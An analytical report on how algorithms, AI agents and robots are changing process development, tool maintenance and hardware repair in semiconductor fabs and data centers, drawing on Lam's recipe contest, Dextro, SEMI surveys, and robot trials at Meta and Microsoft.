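The players had to etch a deep hole, 200 nm wide, into a film of silicon dioxide. Each recipe had 11 settings, including the pressure, the gas flows, two power levels and the temperature of the wafer. For each recipe, the simulator returned six measurements and a cross-sectional picture of the hole. To meet the target, all six measurements had to be within range at once. For instance, the hole had to be deep enough and about as wide at the bottom as at the top, and enough of the protective mask had to survive. Only about one in 35,000 random recipes met the target. Lam charged players a notional $1,000 per recipe and another $1,000 per batch of recipes, based on real costs. Whoever met the target at the lowest cost won.

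Six engineers took part. Three were seniors who had each worked in the field for over seven years, and the other three were juniors still in their first year. All six had doctorates. They made quick progress at first, then struggled to get the last measurements into range. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the juniors for the same progress. The best senior engineer met the target for $105,000, which would cover 84 recipes at the engineers' average of four per batch.

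The three algorithms all used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict the result of every untried recipe and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. The algorithm then tries a recipe that looks promising, or one whose prediction is uncertain enough to make a test worthwhile. The algorithms had no information about etching, did not use the pictures and began with 32 random recipes. Each played 100 games. The table gives the share of games in which they beat the expert's $105,000, first working alone and then using the expert's earliest results and a narrower range for each setting.

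| Statistical model | Alone | With early help from the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | under 1% | 20% |
| Tree-structured Parzen estimator | 2% | 43% |
| Gaussian process | 11% | 42% |

The algorithms won only 13 of 300 games when working alone, partly because each of their recipes cost more. After the random start, they submitted recipes one at a time at $2,000 each, while the engineers' batches of four lowered the price to $1,250 per recipe. The algorithms also needed far more recipes. Lam let one losing game continue, and the cost reached $739,000 before the algorithm met the target.

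The researchers then let the expert play for longer before an algorithm took over. The total cost fell until about midway, then rose. At the best handover point, the Gaussian process algorithm finished for a median total of $52,000, just under half what the expert had spent alone.

Kanarik and colleagues attribute this to the different strengths of engineers and algorithms. An experienced engineer knows roughly how more power or a different gas changes a hole, which avoids a blind search through a huge number of possible recipes. That intuition helps less near the target, because a change that fixes one measurement often spoils another. The engineers varied only one or two settings at a time in 95% of their recipes, while the algorithms varied many together. After the best handover point, each additional recipe from the expert cost money but gave the algorithm little useful information.

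It is uncertain how much of the saving would carry over to a real fab. The contest covered one etching step in a simulator, and the "half" figure comes from comparing the median of 100 algorithm games with a single game by one engineer. The researchers found the best handover point by trying several, whereas a fab would have to choose it beforehand. Engineers might also resist the method, because they like to understand a recipe before they trust it, and some of the algorithms' moves looked like a waste of wafers.

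### What has changed since the contest

Kanarik and colleagues expected that algorithms with built-in knowledge of a process would need less expert help at the start. Research from 2025 and 2026, mostly in simulation, supports this.

Gu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond*, returned to the contest's etching targets with a coauthor from Lam. They trained one neural network to imitate the machine and a second to work backward from the desired hole to a recipe. The second network needed five trials on the simulated machine, compared with 84 for Lam's best engineer and at least 20 for the combination of engineer and algorithm. This comparison favors the new method because the five trials don't include the data used to train the first network, which a fab would have to collect wafer by wafer for a new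 process. Two of the recipe's gas flows lay outside the ranges that Lam's senior and junior engineers had searched, so an expert's limits may sometimes exclude recipes that work.

The best evidence from a real machine concerns laser dicing, in which a laser cuts a finished wafer into chips. Adapting this process to a new product often takes an expert two to four weeks. *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Leeftink, Doll and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that tuned an industrial laser with 11 settings. The algorithm relied on quick optical checks for most of the search and only later used tests in which chips are bent until they break. On product wafers, it found a process that was 34% faster than the expert's and made equally strong chips, and a technician could run the experiments without an expert. An expert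 then made the process faster still, whereas the winning approach in Lam's contest began with an expert and finished with an algorithm. Experts had decided beforehand how to weigh speed against strength. Several of the researchers work for ASMPT, an equipment maker with an interest in the result.

Language models bring knowledge of chipmaking that the algorithms of 2023 lacked. *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) tested agents built on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, both from 2025, on a simulated atomic layer deposition machine, in which two gases react with the wafer in turn and growth levels off once each dose is long enough. The agents had to find suitable doses, and they reported success in all but one run. But when the GPT-5 agent started from very short doses in a slow process, it stopped at a growth rate that averaged only 86% of the maximum. The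 doses the agents chose also varied a good deal between identical runs. An engineer would want to check an agent's claim that it had finished, even on a problem with only two settings.

In lithography, light blurs the pattern on its way to the wafer, so engineers distort the shapes on the mask to compensate. The recipe for these corrections can contain tens of thousands of lines of local rules, and a rule that fixes one spot may spoil another. In *VPEvolve*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) had a language model edit such recipes using process manuals, layout-analysis tools and a commercial lithography simulator. After each trial, the model recorded lessons and the conditions under which they applied. On 20 test layouts with ten trials each, the average worst edge-position error fell from 20.2 nm to 10.5 nm. Bayesian optimization reached only 19.8 nm because it could adjust existing settings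 but not write new rules. Six other language-model agents with the same editing actions got no lower than 17.1 nm, so the tools and the learning method seem to matter a great deal.

These results weaken the idea that software needs an engineer to start the search. They provide less evidence about whether software or an engineer would win a new contest, because none of the four studies compared a language-model agent with an engineer on the same task, and only the laser study used a real machine.

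### SK hynix's AI agents at Cheongju

SK hynix has begun testing AI agents in its factories. These programs plan and carry out several steps on their own. TrendForce's *AI Agents Enter Chipmaking*, citing the Korean outlet The Elec, describes a phased introduction on the packaging and testing lines in Cheongju, South Korea. SK hynix has not disclosed which machines are involved. It is checking how the machines perform and how reliably the agents work in production, and expects to finish by the end of the year.

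According to the same report, SK hynix has tied the performance ratings of employees who approve equipment to successful validation of the AI software. This may overcome some of the resistance that Kanarik and colleagues expected, but it also gives those employees a reason to pass the software. An announcement that the trial succeeded would be more convincing if it included error rates or the number of times staff had to overrule an agent.

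SK hynix's main claim so far is that AI has cut the time for tasks such as equipment maintenance and defect analysis by more than 50%. Its vice president Do Seung-yong said this at a conference in March 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030* (2026). He apparently gave no baseline, and it's unclear whether he meant working hours or the time until a problem was solved. These can differ a lot. For example, if diagnosis takes up 30% of a machine's downtime, halving it reduces the downtime by only 15%. No outside group appears to have checked this claim or the earlier ones about virtual metrology.

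Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix bets on 3-D stacking as next frontier in AI memory* (2026) describes a system, still in development in September, that detects problems on a production line, analyzes their causes and recommends a response. Employees then decide what to do. SK hynix wants an autonomous fab by 2030, mainly to increase output. In The Korea Times (2026), Do explained that demand for AI chips is growing faster than the industry can build fabs, so existing ones have to produce more. A company with that aim could well keep its engineers and give each more machines to look after.

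### Unfamiliar faults and new processes

Yield engineers are hardest to replace when a fault is new. Suppose chips near the edge of some wafers fail the final test. Every sensor trace looked normal, and the wafers went through 600 steps over three months. The engineer starts by looking for process chambers that the bad wafers have in common. With ten possible chambers at each step, there are 6,000 to check, and a statistical test that wrongly flags 1% of the working ones will produce about 60 false leads.

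More data won't rule out every false cause. An etching machine may appear to cause defects only because most of its wafers came from a faulty deposition chamber. Speakers at SEMI's workshop considered purely statistical AI unreliable for finding root causes because of such misleading correlations, and recommended models of cause and effect instead.

An engineer uses physics to shorten the list. Failures in a ring around the wafer's edge point to steps where the temperature or gas flow differs there. The engineer can then cut open a failed chip and examine it under an electron microscope, or split a lot and send half of it through a different chamber. Software could propose these experiments, and the MES could route the split lot. But Li and colleagues' agent gets a result from its simulator after every trial, while the engineer may wait weeks for the split lot to reach the test that shows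 the fault. Trial and error is much slower in a fab, so it helps to have a good idea of the cause before the first trial.

A model has even less data to learn from when a process is new. Semiconductor Engineering's *Balancing AI And Engineering Expertise In The Fab* explains that clean data are scarce for each new stack of layers on a wafer, so a model tends to memorize its few examples instead of finding a general rule. Kanarik and colleagues expected human knowledge to matter most in wide searches of this kind, and algorithms to do better where a known process only needs retuning, for example to make one chamber match another. A mature fab could therefore probably automate more of this work than one introducing a new generation of chips.

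Lam also gave the players in its contest a target, which spared them an important part of the job. In a new process, engineers have to decide what each of the hundreds of steps should achieve. If a later step can't fill a hole that an earlier one etched, they may have to change the shape of the hole and develop both recipes again.

Qualification, the proof that a product can be made reliably, can take half the time needed to introduce it, according to Porsche Consulting's *From Hype to Impact*. Physical stress tests often run for thousands of hours. The consultancy estimates that AI could shorten the whole introduction by 37%, but it still considers physical qualification indispensable and notes that there is little historical data to train a virtual version.

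Access to machines is another bottleneck. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Inside SK hynix’s $655 million chip test bed*, an executive of the equipment maker TES says evaluating a new material takes six months to two years, partly because a supplier has to find a suitable machine and get time on it. SK hynix is building a test fab in Yongin with 51 machines of the types used in production, so that suppliers don't have to wait as long. With an AI system that designed better experiments, suppliers would need fewer hours on those machines, but they would still have to wait for access.

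## Maintaining chipmaking tools and Lam Research's Dextro

Run-to-run control can only postpone chamber cleaning. Fabs schedule this work as part of preventive maintenance (PM): inspecting, cleaning, replacing and calibrating parts before they cause a failure. An hour of PM typically saves three to four hours of unplanned maintenance, according to a McKinsey report cited in Semiconductor Engineering's *Using Predictive Maintenance To Boost IC Manufacturing Efficiency*. Fab managers still spend 40–70% of their time on unexpected equipment failures, according to an estimate from SEMI's workshop on sensors and AI.

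### One job on an etch chamber

In an etch chamber, a plasma (an electrically charged gas) removes material from the film on a wafer. It also wears down the parts around the wafer, such as the ring that encircles it, and leaves a layer of polymer on the chamber walls. Flakes of polymer can fall on the wafer, and a worn ring distorts the etch near the wafer's edge. Fabs rely mostly on field experience to decide when to open the chamber. Conditions inside chambers vary so much that engineers find it hard to model how long a part will last.

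The details differ between machines, but a typical job looks like this:

| Step | Work for hands | Work for judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Vent: flush out process gas, then let in nitrogen up to normal pressure | Lock off power and gas lines | Make sure that no toxic gas or high voltage remains |
| Open | Undo bolts, lift the lid with a hoist | Little |
| Remove worn parts | Lift out rings and liners without chipping them | Decide which other parts will last until the next job |
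| Clean | Wipe or scrape polymer off walls and out of corners | Decide when the chamber is clean enough, spot damaged coatings |
| Refit | Seat new parts and rubber seals, tighten bolts in the right order | Notice a part that doesn't sit properly |
| Pump down | None, unless there is a leak | Tell a leak from moisture |
| Run test wafers | None, since the machine loads them itself | Interpret odd results |
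| Requalify | None | Return the chamber to production or open it again |

Most of the manual work comes in the middle of the job, but the hardest judgments often come at the end, when the chamber is closed again and nobody can look inside.

Pumping down shows how the two depend on each other. To check the seals, the machine closes the valve to the vacuum pump and measures how fast the pressure rises. The leak rate is

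Q = V · Δp / Δt,

where V is the chamber's volume and Δp is the rise in pressure during the time Δt. If the pressure in a 60-liter chamber rises by 1 millitorr (about a millionth of an atmosphere) per minute, Q corresponds to roughly 0.08 cubic centimeters of outside air per minute. But water that evaporates from freshly cleaned walls also raises the pressure. That effect fades as the walls dry, while a leak lets in air at a steady rate. Software can make this distinction. If there is a leak, though, a technician may have to blow helium around each seal until a detector finds some inside the chamber, then vent the chamber, open it and reseat the seal.

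### What Dextro does

Lam Research, the company behind the contest between engineers and algorithms, launched a robot for part of this work in December 2024. Dextro is a robot arm on a cart. A person brings the cart to the machine and docks it, and an engineer or technician then operates the arm from a distance. The arm swaps the tool at its end to suit the task. Oitzman (2024), in *Lam Research’s Dextro cobot boosts semiconductor production efficiency*, lists three tasks, along with Lam's claims for them:

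- Dextro installs and compresses parts that wear out, more than twice as accurately as a person. This improves the etch at the wafer's edge.
- It tightens the bolts that seal the vacuum to exact specifications. People make errors in up to 5% of cases, which can cause temperature deviations in the chamber.
- It removes polymer from the side walls without anyone having to take the lower chamber apart. People who do this by hand need heavy breathing equipment.

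All of these figures come from the company that sells the robot. The 5% is also ambiguous. If it meant 5% of bolts, a technician tightening 20 bolts per job would get at least one wrong in 64% of jobs (1 − 0.95^20), which seems too high for a working fab. Lam more likely means 5% of jobs, or the worst case it has seen.

Oitzman also writes that the maintenance tasks require sub-micron precision. The arm is a standard UR5e from the Danish company Universal Robots, which rates the arm's repeatability at 0.03 mm, or 30 microns. Any finer precision would have to come from the tool at the end of the arm or from self-aligning parts. The arm can carry 5 kg, enough for a ring but not for a chamber lid.

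Dextro takes up to 30 minutes to service a chamber, including docking, and the same task takes two to four times as long by hand. One unit can service up to 100 chambers if each needs it once a month. At 30 minutes per chamber, that is 50 hours of work a month, compared with 100–200 hours by hand. If an engineer stays with the robot throughout, the fab saves 50–150 hours of labor a month for every 100 chambers, or between a third of a full-time job and nearly a whole one.

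Dextro does only part of the maintenance job, so it reduces the chamber's total downtime by a smaller percentage than it reduces the time for its own task. If a chamber is out of production for 12 hours and Dextro shortens one task from 90 minutes to 30, the chamber returns an hour earlier, a saving of 8%. Preventing mistakes could save almost as much time. If 5% of jobs went wrong and each mistake added another 12 hours, avoiding them would save an average of 36 minutes per job.

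### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

At launch, Lam said that multiple advanced fabs around the world had deployed Dextro, but not how many. A Samsung vice president in charge of memory etching praised the robot in the announcement. At the time, Dextro worked with two series of Lam's Flex etch machines. By early 2026 it supported six types of Lam machine, according to Futurum's *Lam Research Q2 FY 2026 Highlights AI-Driven Demand and Packaging Gains*. Lam had more than 100,000 chambers in use by then. If all of them were compatible and each robot covered 100, about 1,000 robots could visit them all monthly.

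According to a summary on the investor site FN2, Lam has since announced a smaller version of Dextro with ten times the computing power and scheduled its first shipment for a deposition machine. In its earnings call for the June 2026 quarter, Lam listed Dextro among the services that were selling well, according to Statementdog's transcript, *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

This is good evidence that chipmakers are buying the robot. There seems to be no evidence on how much labor or downtime it has saved them, and Samsung's plans suggest that much work remains. In September 2026 Samsung set up a permanent team to develop robots for its fabs, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants* (2026). The team will probably start with equipment maintenance, which contractors and on-site engineers do now. It is still defining the robots'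 routes, their work areas and how the fab stores parts. Industry officials named Dextro as an example of what Samsung might build.

### SEMI's survey on maintenance robots

SEMI published a white paper on PM automation in 2026. Its Korean working group wrote the paper, drawing on interviews and a survey that ran from July 6 to August 31, 2025. SEMI had invited chipmakers, equipment suppliers, integrators and solution providers worldwide (Shim, 2025, *Charting the Path to Autonomous Fab*). The 79 respondents included people from Intel, Samsung and SK hynix.

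Shim, in *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation as a Key Enabler*, reports an average gap of more than eight years between recognition of the need for standards and deployment. This figure appears to be a forecast rather than a measured delay. According to Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Industry*, survey respondents estimated how long the industry would need to achieve PM automation. Their answers averaged 8.23 years, which points to late 2033, counted from the survey. About half of them said ten years, so the other half must have averaged about 6.5, which points to early 2032.

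Shim also reports that more than 97% of component logistics isn't designed for robots. A new part may arrive in a bag or box that only a person can open, with a label that only a person can read. It's unclear what SEMI counted, but 77 of the 79 respondents would be 97.5%, so the figure may be a share of answers rather than a share of parts. It is consistent with a Tom's Hardware article, *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*, which reports that even modern fabs need workers to unpack products and move materials between floors.

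SEMI wants standards in eight areas. Shim only names them, so the explanations here are approximate:

- Robot-ready equipment: bolts, handles and openings that a robot can see and reach.
- Universal robot interfaces: the same docking points and connections on every maker's machines.
- Data dictionaries and communication protocols: one name and format for the same sensor reading or part.
- Logistics and packaging: boxes and labels that robots can handle.
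- Modular equipment: units that a robot can swap whole, leaving the repair for later.
- Cleanliness and safety: limits on the particles a robot sheds, and rules for working near people.
- Links between preventive and predictive maintenance: a warning from a sensor triggers the job, instead of the calendar.
- Validation with digital twins: tests of a robot's movements on a software model before it touches a real machine.

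### Interoperability or technology?

SEMI concludes that interoperability, not technology, is the remaining obstacle to autonomous fabs. SEMI writes the industry's standards, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but a good deal of evidence supports it. SEMICON Korea's *Advancing Autonomous Fabs*, the abstract of a keynote by Youbean Kim of Myongji University, reports that 87.3% of respondents in the survey named equipment not designed for automation as a major obstacle. Samsung's new team has run into the same problem. Parts sit in different places on different machines, and each machine has its own maintenance procedure, so Samsung has to standardize the work before it can use robots.

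Engineers who have tried to introduce robots partly agree. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs*, Adrien Plouffe of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries says the biggest challenge is integrating systems, because mobile robots work well with their own software but not with the fab's. Christian Felkel of the robot maker Kuka says few integrators understand both mobile robots and chipmaking. Overhead transport is an encouraging precedent, since fabs automated it with the help of a standard wafer box.

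The same article contains the best evidence against SEMI's view. Joel Warner, an engineer at Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, told a conference around the time of Dextro's development that robots still struggled to fit an O-ring (a rubber seal) into a machine or drive a screw. He said a human hand can move in 23 independent ways, more than most robot hands can. A shared data format would not make rob

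 hands more dexterous, though they have probably improved since then.

Dextro is a useful test of SEMI's claim. Lam makes both the robot and the chambers it works on, so it knows every dimension and doesn't need another company to agree to a standard. If interoperability were the only obstacle, Lam should by now have been able to automate the whole job on at least one of its own machines. Instead, Dextro does a few tasks with a person in control. Lam could answer that it designed these chambers for human technicians and that a chamber built for robots would be much easier to automate, and it may well be right. But redesigning a chamber so that a robot can open, clean and reseal it without spoiling the etch is a hard engineering problem, and somebody has to solve it before the solution can become a standard. Data center operators face a similar choice between building better robots and redesigning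 racks to suit robots.

Standards also take a long time to reach the fab floor. Chipmakers keep machines for many years, so a standard for new equipment would leave most of Lam's 100,000 existing chambers unchanged. Even for something as modest as shared chargers for mobile robots, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron have only begun discussions and have no approved specification or schedule, according to EconoTimes' *Working-Level Staff at Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Discuss Shared Fab Robot* (2026).

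Interoperability is probably the main obstacle to delivering parts and data, but dexterity and equipment design matter at least as much for work inside the chamber.

### Samsung's and SK hynix's goals for 2030

In March 2026 Samsung announced that it would turn its plants in Korea and abroad into AI-powered autonomous factories by 2030. It plans to introduce robots gradually, for managing production lines and equipment, for transport and for assembly. SK hynix also plans an autonomous fab by 2030 but has not named a site. *SK Hynix to build AI‑driven autonomous fab by 2030* (Hornbeck, 2026) describes the plan as combining AI that makes production decisions and schedules maintenance, robots on the clean room floor, and digital twins for testing changes.

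Both companies had people in SEMI's survey, where respondents on average expected PM automation around 2033. The companies' goals and this forecast could both turn out right if an "autonomous" fab can still have technicians. KyeungTai Kim, a consultant at the factory software company Miracom, points out in SEMICON Korea's *Considerations for Realizing Autonomous Manufacturing by AX* that companies use the word for many different things and keep the details of their roadmaps confidential. He thinks an autonomous factory has to keep running with little or no interruption even when something exceptional happens. He places most manufacturers at levels 2 (monitoring) and 3 (control) of a Korean five-level scale, where level 5 is autonomous operation.

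Samsung has gone furthest with the software. Executive Vice President Yongho Song said at an Nvidia conference in March that its AI agents diagnose faults from production data and immediately start a response, according to Asia Economy. Samsung has also built a digital twin of its first Pyeongtaek plant. Its work on robots is much less advanced. Samsung has shown its humanoid maintenance robot only in the March roadmap video, and six months later its robot team was still working out where robots should drive.

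Song also said that the system cuts recovery time to about a third. It's unclear whether Samsung measured this on a production line, since he made the claim while describing how robots and the digital twin would work together, and he apparently gave no baseline. Even if diagnosis and parts delivery were instant, recovery time could fall to a third only if the repair and test wafers originally took up no more than a third of it, or if Samsung sped those up too.

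The robots already working in fabs do easier tasks. The Taiwanese chipmaker UMC has piloted mobile robots for inspection rounds at its Fab 12A and intends to use them across its fabs. These robots can read a gauge or find a hot pump without touching anything, which gives technicians more time for the repairs they still have to make themselves.

### ASML's field engineers

A fab's own technicians need outside help with the most complex machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Its newest model arrives in about 250 crates, and about 250 engineers need around six months to install it. ASML also keeps service engineers at or near its customers' fabs.

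They can do much of their diagnostic work remotely. To make EUV light, a laser hits tens of thousands of tin droplets a second, and some of the tin ends up on the mirror that collects the light. A specialist in the Netherlands can see from the machine's data that the mirror is losing reflectivity. When ASML's experts couldn't travel during the pandemic, they used headsets to guide local engineers, who did the repairs by hand.

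Fahad Golra of the equipment software company Agileo Automation warns in a guest article for SEMI that any patch or remote session can move a machine away from the configuration the fab has validated. An update that would be harmless on an office computer could change a production machine's timing. Fabs therefore need a record of every remote session and what it changed.

Some chipmakers in China lost this support in October 2022, when new US export rules barred Americans from helping with advanced chip production there. ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers. The Wall Street Journal reported that Lam and another American equipment maker, KLA, had suspended support for machines already installed at the Chinese memory maker YMTC and had withdrawn staff from its site. YMTC kept producing and has since brought out newer generations of chips, so its own engineers and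 other suppliers must have covered much of the work.

A fab with EUV machines would probably find this much harder. YMTC has none, because the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to export them to China. YMTC could also turn to Chinese equipment makers to replace some of what it lost, but no other company makes complete EUV machines or has ASML's experience in repairing them. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could disable its machines in Taiwan remotely if China invaded. If ASML didn't disable a fab's EUV machines, a fab cut off from the company could keep them running until it ran out of spare parts or had a fault that its own engineers couldn't diagnose.

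## Replacing server hardware in Meta's robot trials

ASML's specialists in the Netherlands can diagnose a machine remotely, but someone at the fab has to repair it. Data centers divide the work similarly, except that their software can also fix many faults by itself.

### Faults that need no visit

Nearly every server in a large data center contains a baseboard management controller, a small computer with its own network connection that keeps running while the server is off. An engineer on another continent can use it to switch the server off and on, read its temperatures and change its settings. If the controller hangs, the engineer can often cut power to the server's socket, because many racks have power strips that take commands over the network.

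The controller can also set a server to start from the network instead of its own disk and fetch a fresh operating system. Installation software does this for thousands of servers without anyone touching them.

Much of the diagnosis is automatic too. Monitoring software counts corrected memory errors, failed disk reads and lost packets. When a count passes a limit, it can move the server's work to a healthy machine, restart the server, reinstall the server's software and test it again. Moving the work is easy for a website, since other servers already run the same program. A training run on thousands of GPUs usually has to stop while a spare replaces the faulty server, then continue from its last saved state.

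If the tests still fail, the software opens a ticket for a technician. Companies that rent space in someone else's data center buy this help as a service called remote hands. Their engineer writes the instructions, and a technician at the site carries them out. Some jobs take under a minute, such as replacing a failed drive, which often slides out of the front while the server keeps running. To replace a dead memory module, the technician has to disconnect the server, slide it out of the rack, open it and find the right slot.

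### A ticket for an unreliable link

Network faults can take several visits. Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, describe how Microsoft's technicians deal with a "flapping" link, one that works normally for a while and then loses many packets. The usual order is:

1. Reseat the transceiver, the plug-in module that turns electrical signals into light and back. The technician pulls it out, waits a few seconds and pushes it in again. This restarts the module and may improve a corroded contact.
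2. Clean the transceiver and the end of the fiber cable. An 800 Gbps link can have eight fibers in one cable, and the technician has to inspect each of them.
3. Replace the transceivers and then the cable, which usually means laying a new fiber beside and above the racks.
4. Replace the network card or the switch.

The first step works surprisingly often. If it doesn't, the link starts flapping again and the software opens another ticket. Most physical repairs at large cloud companies take days, though urgent ones take hours. If each ticket took two days, a link that needed the first three steps would be unreliable for about six days.

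Technicians can also cause new faults. To reach one transceiver, they have to push other cables aside, and the movement can make those links lose packets. This risk is one reason operators do little preventive work on their hardware.

Hong and his coauthors, all at Microsoft Research, expect robots to cut repair times from hours or days to minutes. They haven't shown this in a working data center, but it's plausible, because most of the delay is waiting. A robot that needs 20 minutes for a job a technician does in five still finishes first if it can start at once and the technician can't come until tomorrow. But the robot would already have to be in the right row and able to work alone.

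### Meta's machines

Meta's trials are the best documented. WIRED revealed them in August 2026, based on anonymous interviews with current and former employees. Meta did not comment on the trials. Other outlets have mostly retold WIRED's report, so they don't independently confirm it. Bai's *Meta prova i robot nei data center* (2026) gives one of the fuller accounts, and TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) gives a shorter one in English.

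| Machine | Job | Place | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving tugger | Moves heavy racks | Several sites, including Iowa and Virginia | In use |
| Inventory robot | Reads barcodes, looks for faults | Several sites, including Iowa and Virginia | In use |
| Robotic "finger" | Presses power buttons | Some sites | In use |
| Kinova Gen3 arm | Switches servers off and on, cuts power | Not disclosed | Trial |
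| Two dual-armed Watney robots | Cabling | Altoona, Iowa | Trial since June 2025 |
| ABB robots | Reseat components | New Albany, Ohio | Trial |

The tugger has the easiest job because racks have standard dimensions, the floor is flat and the robot never has to reach inside a rack. TechRadar's *Facebook is trialing robots that can autonomously move massive computer racks* describes motorized carts, made by Jtec, that can carry a fully equipped rack, which no person could move alone.

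Meta developed the inventory robot, a wheeled vehicle, itself. The robot first read barcodes and now also inspects faults, although tbreak, a technology site, describes the inspections as still a test. Its camera is grayscale and can't tell a green indicator light from a red one, so a person still has to check some faults. A color camera would presumably solve this cheaply. The robot also struggles with corners and with cables on the floor. Meta has only a few of these robots, so staff have to move them between buildings, opening the doors and steering by remote control. Two of WIRED's sources called the robot too slow. Meta considered drones as a faster alternative but did not pursue the idea.

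The "finger" presses the power button of a Mac Mini or similar device on a remote operator's command. Meta probably needs it because a Mac Mini is a desktop computer and lacks the management controller that servers have. The need for the Kinova arm is less clear, since software can usually switch a server off and on. The arm would be most useful where the management controller has failed or the machine doesn't have one.

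Watney Robotics, a San Francisco startup founded in 2023, first presented a laundry-folding robot, then turned to data centers in early 2025. A few months later, two of its robots began cabling work in one of the buildings at Altoona, where Meta usually tries out new technology. They still work under human supervision and are slower than a person, but the results are considered promising. The ABB robots at New Albany, part of Meta's Prometheus campus, have four wheels, a scissor lift and an arm with six joints. Meta may later give them other tasks and gradually reduce supervision.

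Workers also complained about the time the robots spend charging. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots aren't equipped for some jobs, such as cabling Nvidia's GB300 systems.

Helen Oleynikova, chief executive of Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that the industry has seen "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution". Her company is developing its own robots to replace parts and restore cables, so she has a reason to play down competitors' robots, but she would also benefit from more confidence in the technology. Earlier attempts support her caution. The trade publication DCD found slow progress and many failures in 2021, according to its later article *Microsoft to create team dedicated to data center automation and robotics*.

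### One technician's 80%

The most widely repeated figure from WIRED's report came from a single data center technician, who estimated that the robots could take over up to 80% of some people's workload if the trial succeeded. TechRepublic ties the estimate to a cable-swapping system. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* turns it into a warning that robots could replace 80% of the human roles.

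These are very different claims. Suppose a quarter of a site's technicians spend nearly all their time on cables, and robots take over 80% of those technicians' work. The site would then need 20% fewer technician hours overall, not counting the hours spent on the robots. The technician presumably knows the cabling work well, but nobody could yet know how much of it a robot still in trials will be able to do.

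Meta says it needs more skilled workers, and it has started a program to train thousands of people a year in electrical, mechanical and plumbing trades. Those jobs are mostly different from swapping cables. Meta could also need fewer technicians per server and still hire more of them, because it's building data centers so quickly.

### How often robots get the plug in

Meta's trials have produced no public success rates, so the best numbers come from laboratories. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (He, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot arm on a board that imitates a data center's fiber switch. The arm had to unplug a fiber connector, wipe its end on a cleaning pad and plug it back into the same port.

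The researchers, who all work at the chipmaker Analog Devices, had first tried a conventional program on a different set of connectors. It located the connectors with cameras and calculated each movement, but it was sensitive to lighting and needed a lot of reprogramming even for a similar connector with a different number of contacts. For the fiber task they switched to imitation learning. A person guided the arm through about 100 demonstrations of each phase, and a neural network learned to predict the next movements from camera images and joint positions. The network predicts about one second of movement at a time, and the arm carries out only the first fifth before the network predicts again.

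The best version used two cameras and scored 76%, compared with 36% for a single camera. The score averages how often the robot grasped the connector and how often it reinserted it. Each version had 48 trials, so 76% is 73 successes out of a possible 96. Across the five versions with some depth information, the robot grasped the connector in 42 to 47 trials. The best version therefore made 26 to 31 successful insertions, completing the whole job in 54–65% of its trials. The same calculation gives 25% for the single-camera version.

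The trial conditions were easy, because every other port on the board was empty. The researchers considered the robot's simple two-finger gripper too clumsy for a crowded board. The robot failed when someone removed a red block from the background, or when a cable on its arm hung differently than in training. Cropping the images and securing the cable solved these problems, but the view in a real data center changes whenever somebody works on a rack.

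The software also could not directly detect whether the plug was properly in the port. It ended the insertion phase when the gripper had opened for long enough or a minute had passed. Robots in a working data center could also check the network, which shows within seconds whether a link has come back.

*Contact Harness* (2026) reports a better result for robots controlled by a vision-language model, an AI that works with images and text. The robots inserted connectors such as Ethernet, USB and DisplayPort plugs in 136 of 150 trials, or 91%. In some failures, a small plug rotated between the robot's fingers, which couldn't grip harder without damaging their touch sensors. A Micro USB plug was so small that it looked too blurry on camera to tell whether it had jammed.

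A 91% success rate is too low for a job with many connectors. If a robot had to insert ten plugs and each attempt succeeded independently, it would get all ten right the first time in only about 39% of cases. If it could detect each failure and retry once with the same chance of success, that would rise to about 92%. In practice, a retry may well fail for the same reason as the first attempt.

Microsoft has shown the longest sequence of this kind. According to Microsoft's *CRAFT*, a web page about its robotics team, a robot removed and replaced every connector on a GB200 GPU switch, part of an Nvidia AI system one generation older than the GB300. The robot guides each connector into its port by measuring forces. Microsoft claims a "high success rate" without giving a number. The robot also worked on a single switch in a workshop, which is much easier to reach than a switch in a full rack.

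### Robots for today's racks

Microsoft designs its robots around the cables and modules already in use. One has a slim gripper that slides between the cables, moves them gently apart and grips the transceiver's pull tab without pressing on the fiber. A second machine detaches the cable, photographs the ends of the fibers, cleans whatever is dirty and reassembles everything. It inspects eight fibers in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person. The two machines together take a few minutes to do the whole job. If a part still looks dirty after cleaning, the robot calls a person.

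Microsoft has tested a two-armed system for very crowded racks. One arm parts the cables with a tool modeled on a chopstick, and the other inserts the transceiver. The arms are the same model that Lam uses for Dextro, and they are strong enough to lift a transceiver but not most servers.

According to Paul Golding, who follows robotics at Analog Devices, the company's customers increasingly say they want humanoid robots, which could work in hotter, dark data centers. Hong and colleagues at Microsoft think humanoids are the wrong choice. Racks can be more than two meters tall, and a humanoid, like a person, would find it hard to lift heavy equipment out at head height. Technicians sometimes pull on a cable because they can't get their fingers through the narrow gaps between cables to reach the module, and a robot hand modeled on ours would have the same trouble. A set of small machines with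 shared parts should also be cheaper to repair than a humanoid.

They also offer a scale for data center automation, again adapted from the one for self-driving cars. It grades the repairs themselves, unlike the Applied Materials scale. Technicians do everything by hand at Level 0 and use automated devices at Level 1. At Level 2, robots do particular tasks under supervision or by teleoperation. At Level 3, robots complete whole tasks with little supervision, and at Level 4 nobody supervises any repair. The Watney robots at Altoona and Lam's Dextro both seem to be at Level 2.

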